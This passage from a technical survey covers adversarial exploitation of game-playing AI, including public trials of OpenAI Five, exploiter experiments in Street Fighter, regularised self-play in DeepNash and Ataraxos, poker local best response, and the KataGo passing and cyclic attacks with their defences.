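The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz had a better opportunity to learn from experience. In December 2018 he lost all five games of a series against a preliminary version of AlphaStar, which could see more of the map and act more often than the final version. He then won a follow-up game against an early prototype with a more restricted view. One win against a changed opponent does not establish a repeatable weakness, and it is weak evidence about the program that later played on Battle.net.

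### OpenAI Five's public trial

OpenAI invited the public to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five, which had trained without exploiters to play the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a training run in which the latest version played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. Playing older versions was meant to stop the agent from forgetting how to beat strategies it no longer used. Training also varied the heroes and the items they bought to expose the agent to a wider range of situations.

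OpenAI Five also favoured older opponents that still gave it trouble. Each of the $N$ past versions had a quality score $q_i$, and the program chose version $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. If the current agent won, the program lowered that opponent's score:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{N p_i},$$

where $\eta$ was 0.01. If the current agent lost, the score stayed the same. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for how often each opponent is chosen. Averaged over all the games against past versions, the expected fall in $q_i$ per game is $\eta/N$ times the agent's win rate against version $i$. Opponents that the agent beats more often therefore drop out of training sooner. The aim resembles that of AlphaStar's weighting, but all of OpenAI Five's past opponents were its own earlier versions, and none had trained specifically to exploit it.

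OpenAI had reason to expect weaknesses. In 2017 it let players at a tournament try to beat an earlier bot, which played a one-against-one version of the game, by any means they could find. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 games and three types of successful exploit:

- Players lured the opposing side's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them as soon as the soldiers appeared. Dozens of soldiers ended up following the player, and the bot eventually lost its defensive tower.
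- Players bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, killed it once, and used their lead to kill it again.
- Several highly ranked players killed the bot with an early attack that required a lot of skill.

The first exploit resembles the adversarial policies in You Shall Not Pass and Go because it put the bot in a strange situation instead of outplaying it in a normal game. When OpenAI announced the public trial, it said that the earlier bot had been exploitable and that it did not know how far OpenAI Five had the same problem.

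OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. It then played in a trial called OpenAI Five Arena from 18 to 21 April. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games in the trial, and that OpenAI Five won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost the other 42 to 29 teams.

Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI Five won, sometimes right after the heroes were chosen. Most of these teams probably expected to lose, but some may have left for technical or personal reasons. OpenAI Five won 99.0% of the 4,117 games that were not abandoned.

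According to GamesBeat, four teams won two games in a row, three teams won three games, and one team won ten. Those ten wins are almost a quarter of all human wins and the trial's best evidence of a repeatable weakness. But the counts alone do not show whether the team had found an exploit or was simply strong and persistent.

The trial tested exploitability better than AlphaStar's anonymous games did, because players knew their opponent and could try again. But the search for exploits was still small. The average team played 2.3 games, and GamesBeat estimated that all the play against people equaled what OpenAI Five generated in about 12 minutes of training. OpenAI Five also supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which limited the strategies players could try.

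OpenAI later trained a much more successful opponent for a different purpose. During the original agent's ten months of training, OpenAI had adapted it instead of starting again whenever its network or the game changed. To check how much time and computation this had saved, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five after using about 150 units of computation, compared with 770 for the original.

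Under Tseng and colleagues' definition, this means that OpenAI Five's training-compute robustness, at a tolerated failure level of 2%, is at most about a fifth of the compute used to train it. The comparison somewhat favors Rerun, which used settings that OpenAI had discovered during the original run. Rerun was also a better player in general, so its success does not reveal an adversarial policy. Even so, OpenAI Five lost only 42 of 7,257 games to people but almost every game to Rerun, which took far less compute to train.

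### New exploiters in Street Fighter

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against agents trained in a league and by several other methods. Both players controlled Ryu in Street Fighter II. The agents saw the screen as a small image and could perform complicated special moves with a single action. Ding's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning*, includes the same experiment.

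The comparison covered five PPO-based methods for training two players. Independent learning trains each player against the other's current version. Two-timescale learning does the same, but one player learns much more slowly. The other three methods were fictitious self-play, PSRO and a league. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side of the screen.

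Every method started from an agent trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. This agent also served as the baseline. Li and colleagues then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. They repeated this with three random seeds.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the agent on the left of the screen and the second is for the agent on the right. The last column is the exploiter's average win rate, so lower is better for the defended agent.

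| Method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

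Li and colleagues conclude that methods such as PSRO and league training can make agents more robust. The league and PSRO agents did resist better than the single-player baseline, but the exploiter still won at least 88% of games against every agent. Win rates this high also support their conclusion that no method came close to equilibrium, which win rates only slightly above one half would not.

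The league's advantage in robustness over the baseline does not extend to independent learning. The league used about 14 times as many training steps as independent learning, and its best agent on the left had an Elo rating 600 points higher. Yet exploiters won 94% of games against the league's agents on both sides, compared with 96% and 91% against the independent learners. With only three seeds and standard deviations of up to five percentage points, these results do not show that either method was more robust.

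The games within the league would have given a more favourable impression. At one stage of training, the current main agent for the left side usually beat every right-side opponent except the current main agent for that side. AlphaStar's developers relied partly on results of this kind, but in Street Fighter such results did not predict how well a new exploiter could perform.

The result may not apply to AlphaStar. Li and colleagues trained on a single server, and their whole league took fewer steps than one AlphaStar main agent took between saved copies. They also had no large collection of human games to start from, and their agents were far from superhuman. The game's built-in opponent had a higher Elo rating than most of the agents in the comparison. A larger league might have found and repaired more weaknesses. The final win rates also don't show how much training the exploiters needed,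 so the league may have delayed the attack without preventing it, as larger populations did in Laser Tag.

Li and colleagues also had people play against the agents. The agents showed some sensible behaviour, such as defending when attacked, but people could beat them fairly consistently by holding a defensive posture and using low kicks at the right moments. The researchers do not say how many people took part or how many games they won. If this tactic works as reliably as they describe, the agents also fail the test of human robustness, since an ordinary player could use it intentionally and repeatedly.

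## Regularised self-play in poker and Stratego

Populations and leagues counter cycling by keeping old opponents in training. Regularised self-play methods instead change the learning rule so that a single agent playing itself settles near an equilibrium. The final network is the strategy, so there is no average or mixture to compute afterwards. Researchers developed these methods mainly for games with hidden information, where a good player has to be unpredictable.

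### Why plain self-play circles

A policy-gradient learner raises the probability of actions that score above its average and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose the earlier rock-paper-scissors player (rock 0.5, paper 0.3, scissors 0.2) trains against an identical copy. Rock averages −0.1, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2, so both players shift towards paper. Once they play paper often enough, scissors scores best, and they shift towards scissors.

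Following the scores never moves the learner towards the equilibrium. The player averages zero against its copy, and would also average zero if it used all three moves equally. Shifting towards the higher-scoring moves therefore takes the policy at a right angle to the direction of the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, the policy would circle the equilibrium forever at the same distance. Real steps have some length, so each straight step ends slightly outside the circle and the policy drifts outwards.

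### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, add a pull towards a fixed reference policy, which they call the magnet. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses each new policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q_t(A)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

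Here $q_t(A)$ is the average score of action $A$ against the current opponent. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The second term penalises distance from the reference policy $\rho$, with strength $\alpha$. The third keeps the new policy close to the current one, and a larger $\eta$ allows larger steps. When there are finitely many actions, the solution is

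$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}}.$$

Suppose $\eta=1$ and the reference policy plays each move a third of the time. With no penalty ($\alpha=0$), the update multiplies each probability by $e^{q}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the player above, this gives 0.452, 0.405 and 0.164 for rock, paper and scissors before rescaling, and 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16 after. With $\alpha=1$, the update also takes square roots before rescaling, which brings the probabilities closer together, to 0.39, 0.37 and 0.24. The table continues both calculations, with the probabilities in the same order.

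| Step | No penalty | Exploitability | With penalty | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.39, 0.37, 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.34, 0.51, 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34, 0.38, 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.23, 0.60, 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.32, 0.37, 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.08, 0.38, 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.23, 0.06, 0.71 | 0.65 | about 1/3 each | under 0.01 |
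| 12 | 0.79, 0.03, 0.18 | 0.61 | about 1/3 each | under 0.001 |

Without the penalty, the player cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, committing more heavily each time. With the penalty, it still cycles but spirals in towards the solution. Sokota and colleagues prove that the distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor at every step, provided $\alpha$ is positive and $\eta$ is small enough relative to $\alpha$. In this example, the factor is at most one half.

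The method looks better in this example than it would in general because the reference policy is already the equilibrium. In general, the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, where each player gives up some score to stay closer to random play. Suppose paper scores two points for beating rock instead of one. The Nash equilibrium is then rock 1/4, paper 1/4 and scissors 1/2. With a uniform reference and $\alpha=1$, self-play converges to a strategy with exploitability 0.13. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 reduces this to 0.034, but the theorem then requires smaller steps, so learning is slower.

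Another remedy is to make the trained policy the new reference and have the players train again. Doing this with the policy reached at $\alpha=0.1$ lowers exploitability from 0.034 to 0.005.

Researchers use these methods in ways the theory does not yet cover. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent when the reference changes or the penalty shrinks during training. For games with several moves, Sokota and colleagues' proof applies to a representation of whole strategies, whereas reinforcement learning usually updates each decision separately. In their experiments, updating each decision separately also converged in small games. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can reach a regularised equilibrium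 in imperfect-information games with several moves. "Best-iterate" means the guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, whereas a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 private hands. The best poker programs reason about every hand an opponent might hold, but Stratego has too many arrangements for this approach.

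Julien Perolat and others at DeepMind published DeepNash, a Stratego program, in *Science*, in 2022. It learned from scratch by self-play and used no search. Its learning rule, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), builds the penalty into the rewards. If the players choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first player's reward $r_1$ becomes

$$r_1'=r_1-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\rho_1(a_1)}+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\rho_2(a_2)},$$

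and the second player receives the negative of this. A player therefore pays a charge for choosing an action with a higher probability than the reference policy gives it, and the opponent receives the payment. With $\alpha=0.2$, a player who chooses rock half the time, when the reference chooses it a third of the time, pays about 0.08 points for each rock. The altered game is still zero-sum because every charge to one player is a gain to the other.

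The procedure then repeats three steps:

1. Fix a reference policy and add the charges to the rewards.
2. Train by self-play until the policy settles at the equilibrium of the altered game.
3. Make that policy the new reference.

If the reference policy stops changing, the trained policy is identical to it, so the regularisation terms are zero and the trained policy is an equilibrium of the original game. This argument assumes that each round of training reaches the equilibrium of the regularised game, but a neural network trained on a finite number of games only approximates it.

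DeepNash beat the existing Stratego programs, which had barely reached amateur level. It also ranked among the top three players on the online platform Gravon, for 2022 and of all time. Google DeepMind (2022) claimed that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore "very hard for an opponent to exploit", and presented the ranking as evidence.

DeepNash's high ranking against people is weak evidence that it is hard to exploit, because KataGo would also rank highly against people. Full Stratego is far too large for anyone to compute a best response, and Rudolph and colleagues' survey of earlier evaluations lists no exact exploitability figure for DeepNash. The claim that it is hard to exploit therefore depends on how closely the training approximated the theory, which nobody has measured in the full game.

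### Ataraxos and repeated play against a champion

Top human players still had the advantage in Stratego after DeepNash. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) present a stronger program, Ataraxos, in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It cost a few thousand dollars to train, whereas they estimate that earlier industrial research on the game cost millions.

Ataraxos starts training with a strong penalty and large updates, then gradually reduces both. Matching the size of the updates to the strength of the penalty prevents the policy from cycling. Reducing the two together allows fast progress early on without leaving a strong pull towards random play at the end. This schedule is a practical answer to the trade-off in the two-point paper example, but convergence has been proved only for a constant penalty.

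One network learns to arrange the pieces and another to move them. A third learns from self-play games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples several possible arrangements of those hidden pieces and plays out candidate moves under each to estimate how good the moves are. It then applies one more learning update to that decision only and picks a move from the result.

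Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player in history. He won 1, drew 4 and lost 15. The researchers spread the games over three weeks to let him prepare, told him that the program would not adapt to him, and paid him extra for each win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, attendees won 2 of 40 games against the program.

Like OpenAI Five's public trial, the series let a human opponent look for weaknesses, but 20 games left very little time to search. Chance also makes a weakness harder to confirm in Stratego than in Go, since a player who wins once can't easily tell whether the plan was sound or the opponent's random choices were unlucky. The result shows that an expert could not find a reliable exploit in three weeks.

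The same team applied these techniques to Barrage Stratego, a game with eight pieces per side that McAleer and colleagues had used to test Pipeline PSRO. The new program won all four 50-game series against three two-time world champions.

Simple self-play has also produced a strong agent for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report that their agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. In a conference paper with the same title, Straka and Schmid explain that they replaced population-based self-play with an ordinary policy-gradient loop. These results show that superhuman play does not require a population, but they don't show that the agent resists a trained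 adversary.

### Regret minimisation and the hidden weakness of poker programs

Before regularised self-play, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) was the standard way to approximate an equilibrium in poker. In each situation, the program calculates how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, giving more weight to situations that chance and the opponent make likely. It adds up these differences over repeated passes to get each action's regret, and on the next pass it plays actions in proportion to their positive regrets. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy over all passes converges to a Nash equilibrium, but the latest strategy may keep cycling, as in fictitious play.

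CFR essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. The resulting program, Cepheus, took more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. The no-limit game allows bets of any size and can have more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Developers therefore ran CFR on a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated the strategy it found to the real game.

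Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how exploitable the results were. They introduced local best response, the poker attack that Timbers and colleagues later generalised. The attacker works as follows:

1. It starts with every possible opposing hand equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, it looks up how often the program would take that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities accordingly.
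3. On its own turn, it considers several bets and works out how often each would make the program fold. It assumes that if the program doesn't fold, neither player will bet again.
4. It picks the action with the highest expected winnings.

This attack plans only one action ahead and needs no training, but the attacker must be able to query the program's strategy for any hand, which is similar to gray-box access.

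Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 24 of one another on this scale. Lisý and Bowling's attack won between 3,302 and 5,062 per hand against the second- and third-placed programs and two earlier entries. A player who folds every hand loses 750, less than a quarter of what each of these programs lost to the attack.

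The competition results did not predict these losses. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four programs, yet it had lost to Slumbot, which lost about 4,000 to the attack. Most of the weakness came from grouping hands together. The attack remained very successful when it used only the bet sizes in the programs' simplified games, so errors in translating bets could not have caused those losses.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. When the attacker used only those actions, it lost 536 per hand, although an exact best response under the same restriction would have won 90. With a wider choice of bets, the attacker won 2,403 per hand, so a tester who ran only the first attack could have wrongly concluded that the program was safe.

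CFR had worked as intended in these programs, producing strategies close to equilibrium in the simplified games, but the programs had to play the full game. The tests covered programs from 2013 to 2016, before Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em, so the figures do not apply to later poker programs.

### Seven methods compared by exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues began their case for ordinary policy-gradient methods by noting that PPO is similar to magnetic mirror descent. Both maximise expected reward, encourage randomness and limit the size of each update. They reasoned that if magnetic mirror descent could do well in games with hidden information, PPO should too.

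They tested this in the five games mentioned earlier. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players make increasingly high claims about all four dice. The other four games are classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex with hidden moves. A player who chooses an occupied cell tries again in the classical version but loses the turn in the abrupt one. The smallest of the five games has about six million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

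A best response is easier to compute than an equilibrium because the opponent's strategy is fixed. The program first converts each player's strategy into a list of probabilities, one for each sequence of that player's own moves. With $x$ and $y$ as the two lists and $A$ as the matrix of payoffs, the first player's average score is

$$x^{\top}Ay.$$

Multiplying $A$ by $y$ gives the value of each of the first player's sequences against the fixed second player. The program then works backwards from the last decisions, picking the best action in each information state. Repeating this for the second player gives the other half of the exploitability formula. The lists take up roughly a thousandth of the space of the full game tree, and the program generates entries of $A$ only as needed, so an ordinary computer can do the calculation.

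The comparison covered seven methods:

- three generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant called phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash
- neural fictitious self-play
- PSRO
- ESCHER, a deep-learning method based on CFR.

For each method and game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, totalling 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best combinations with ten new seeds each, another 1,750 runs, so that lucky seeds would not decide the result. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

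The three generic policy-gradient methods performed about equally well and were the strongest overall. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play matched or approached them in some cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO sometimes found an exact equilibrium in classical Dark Hex, where the first player can always win without randomising, but it did badly in the other hidden-move games. In all four of those games, at least half of PSRO's settings gave an exploitability of 0.98 or more, where the maximum is 1. Head-to-head matches gave a similar ranking.

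Performance depended heavily on the size of PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability over several actions and acts much like a penalty for leaving a uniform reference policy. The best bonus coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven popular software libraries set the default between 0 and 0.01. A population method that beats self-play under such defaults may do so because self-play was badly tuned.

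The good policies were still some way from equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their version of magnetic mirror descent against earlier results, they estimated its exploitability at about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. A form of CFR that stores a separate strategy for every situation reached about 0.001 or less in both games. *NashDreamer* points out that a fixed uniform reference prevents magnetic mirror descent from reaching zero. But R-NaD, which changes its reference to avoid this problem, usually did worse, so the fixed reference was probably not the main obstacle within 10 million steps.

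### What the comparison implies for population defences

With a limited budget and a game of this size, the results favour tuning ordinary self-play before building a population. PSRO must divide its training steps among many responses. When Rudolph and colleagues gave each response up to 20 times as many training games, PSRO's results got worse, perhaps because fewer responses then fitted into 10 million steps. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they divided a fixed amount of training among more adversaries.

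The comparison is weaker evidence against population-based training with more computation, because preliminary experiments suggested that every method would continue to improve after 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, not their many later variants, and did not test a league with dedicated exploiters.

The ranking also cannot establish which method is safest in games too large to solve. Rudolph and colleagues argue that Leduc poker is a poor guide to their own games, because an agent in Leduc repeatedly sees the same few situations, while an agent in a large game must handle situations it has never seen. The same objection applies to extending their results to Stratego.

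Regularisation also addresses only one cause of exploitability. It stops a learner from cycling through strategies, and the randomness it encourages widens the range of positions seen in training. But if self-play almost never reaches some kind of position, the network can misjudge it without losing training games, so training does little to correct the error. Researchers have suggested methods like DeepNash's as protection for Go programs, but a program can have blind spots like KataGo's even if its training never cycles.

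## KataGo trained on positions from known attacks

KataGo's developer tried to remove a blind spot by starting a small share of the program's self-play games from positions that an adversary had used to beat it. The retrained networks soon stopped losing to that adversary. Researchers then trained new adversaries against KataGo networks from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, and found all of them exploitable.

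### Capture, liberties and living groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by occupying its last liberty, then removes its stones from the board.

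A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, and players call it alive. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group is dead if its owner can't save it. When two opposing groups are trying to capture each other and neither has two eyes, the one with more liberties usually wins, so miscounting liberties can lose a game.

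The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the rules used in these experiments, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes in a board position and produces a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Training adjusts the value to match the results of self-play games and the policy to match the moves that KataGo's search prefers.

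In KataGo's tree search, as Wang and colleagues describe it, each visit moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. When it is KataGo's turn at position $x$, the visit follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions explored after move $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for that move, $S$ is the number of positions explored from a given point onwards, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far, and the second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the replies that are worst for KataGo. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

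Search can correct a mistake in the network if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. But if the network rates nearly every move as a certain win, the value estimates hardly distinguish the one move that would avoid disaster from the others. The search may then spend most of its visits on other moves.

### The passing attack and its patch

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner of the board and scattered weak stones through the area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules left them on the board, so KataGo got no points for the empty space around them. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won with the points from its corner.

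The researchers had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and it lost under rules that it had trained on. This counts against some observers' suggestion that it was only following human conventions. In a sample of 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points, although it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

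The adversary's own network predicted the results accurately, so a neural network could judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they were so different from the positions in its self-play games.

The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo did a small search of eight positions, or "visits", per move. The attack weakened partly because the adversary predicted KataGo's replies from the policy alone, as if KataGo did no search. When the adversary also simulated KataGo's search, it won 88% of games at eight visits but only 8% at 16. Simulating the search multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits simulated, which makes this method impractical against deep search.

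The researchers patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely secure territory. This stopped the attack but introduced a new weakness. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and the player who fills one of them first loses the group. Both players should leave it alone, but the patched program had to keep playing and eventually destroyed its own group.

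Wang and colleagues discovered this problem when they trained an adversary starting from an early KataGo network. The adversary repeatedly set up seki positions and beat the patched program, but lost to the original.

### How an adversary captures a ring

The cyclic attack, which became the main target of later defences, works with or without the patch. In it, the adversary captures a group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring, hence the name.

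The adversary trained against eleven successively stronger KataGo networks, and the researchers then raised KataGo's search in stages to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary played only about a million games in training, less than 2% of KataGo's number, but it used about 14% as much computation as KataGo by Wang and colleagues' estimate. The share of computation was higher than the share of games because KataGo searched so deeply in the later games.

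A successful attack usually goes as follows:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo is likely to surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones join up to form a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it.

KataGo could normally save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which has few liberties. An amateur would see this, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The capture then decides the game if the adversary has enough territory elsewhere.

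Wang and colleagues also tried simple fixed strategies, such as playing random moves near the edge, moving in a spiral and mirroring KataGo's moves. The edge strategy won 45% of games as White against the unpatched program without search. None did well against the patched program, or against either version once it examined at least four positions per move, so the cyclic attack depends on more than playing strange moves.

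### How far search helps

The adversary's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two results come from 50 games each, so their margins of error are roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

To find out whether deeper search improved KataGo's judgement, a Go expert on the team studied ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each game, he found the last position where KataGo could still have won, then reran the search with more visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten positions.

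These games were against an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against opponents using at most 256 visits. The finished adversary had practised against deeper search and set traps further ahead. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in a sample with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

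### Attacks on other programs and by human players

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary on two other superhuman Go programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low but still surprising for such a weak player. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, which often differed from those of its actual opponent.

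The attack was much more effective when a person carried it out. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the KGS Go server at the time. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each examined 100,000 positions per move.

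Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 three, five and finally nine extra stones at the start, and won each time. With a nine-stone advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. Other players have used the attack successfully against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

The adversary also played on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice level.

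### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's developer, David Wu, who posts online as lightvector, gives the most detailed explanation. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a Go forum discussion, he suggests that the network evaluates a group by following its stones in every direction and adding up the liberties and eyes it finds. This works if each path ends, but in a large ring the paths lead back to where they started, so the network may count the same liberties several times.

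If a ring has four liberties and the adversary's surrounding groups have six each, the ring will lose the race unless its owner breaks out. A procedure that went round the ring three times would count 12 liberties and rate the ring as safe. Adding more stones to the surrounding groups would not correct this error, because the procedure would still overcount the ring's liberties.

According to lightvector, this faulty method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Large rings are rare, and many are alive anyway. The network also handles small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, easily. Self-play therefore provides little pressure to learn a more complicated method that recognises large rings.

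A few years earlier, the developer had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero and found that they also misjudged such groups. The new element was an opponent that could create these groups deliberately and repeatedly.

Two of Wang and colleagues' findings fit this account. The adversary set up rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12, as expected if only large loops cause trouble. The team also compared the network's internal activity in two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity was similar through layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. Training on attack positions changed many of the same channels.

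These findings link the weakness to a particular part of the network but don't show what that part calculates. The developer described the explanation as a simplification. The explanation also doesn't establish whether other kinds of network would make the same mistake. Tseng and colleagues later tested this with transformers.

### Starting self-play games from attack positions

Beginning in mid-December 2022, KataGo's official training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides. If its network wrongly rated a ring as safe and the ring was then lost, training on the game's result pushed the network towards correcting that rating.

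KataGo's developer had used similar methods before. Tseng and colleagues report that about 14% of the program's self-play games start from chosen positions that rarely come up otherwise. These positions include the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening that early versions of KataGo played badly.

Gleave and colleagues retrained their simulated runner by having it play against the adversary. KataGo instead started some of its training games from chosen positions, so its developer could target the important positions without generating whole games that led up to them. But someone had to know which positions to include. As online players discovered new kinds of ring, the developer added more positions, and the share of games that started from them rose to a few tenths of a percent.

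The original adversary's win rate declined over several hundred million training steps. The adversary lost all 50 games against the network released in May 2023 when KataGo examined 32 positions per move. With less search, KataGo lost 119 of 2,050 games, about 6%. The defence therefore worked well against the attack it was based on, and KataGo remained superhuman in ordinary play.

### The first new ring attack

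Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training, this time against networks trained on attack positions. After another 1,155 Nvidia V100 GPU-days, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 17.5%, though in only 40 games.

The adversary still captured rings, using a slightly different approach. KataGo had learned to handle the examples in its training but not rings in general. The defence did make the attack less reliable, since the original adversary had won 97% of games against an undefended network with the same amount of search.

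The new attack also took more computation per percentage point of win rate. Wang and colleagues suggested that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical. The December 2023 network had received 3.3 times as much training since the defence began as the May network had, so Tseng and colleagues attacked the later network in two ways.

For one attack, researchers took the adversary that had beaten the May network and trained it further against successive KataGo networks. The resulting adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. KataGo needed only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level, so it lost some games even with about a thousand times that much search.

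This adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, whereas the original attack allowed more variety. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training on attack positions left fewer variations that work. That would be a partial success for the defence, but an adversary needs only one working variation if it can use it repeatedly.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues started the other attack from an early adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings, and it found a different weakness. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

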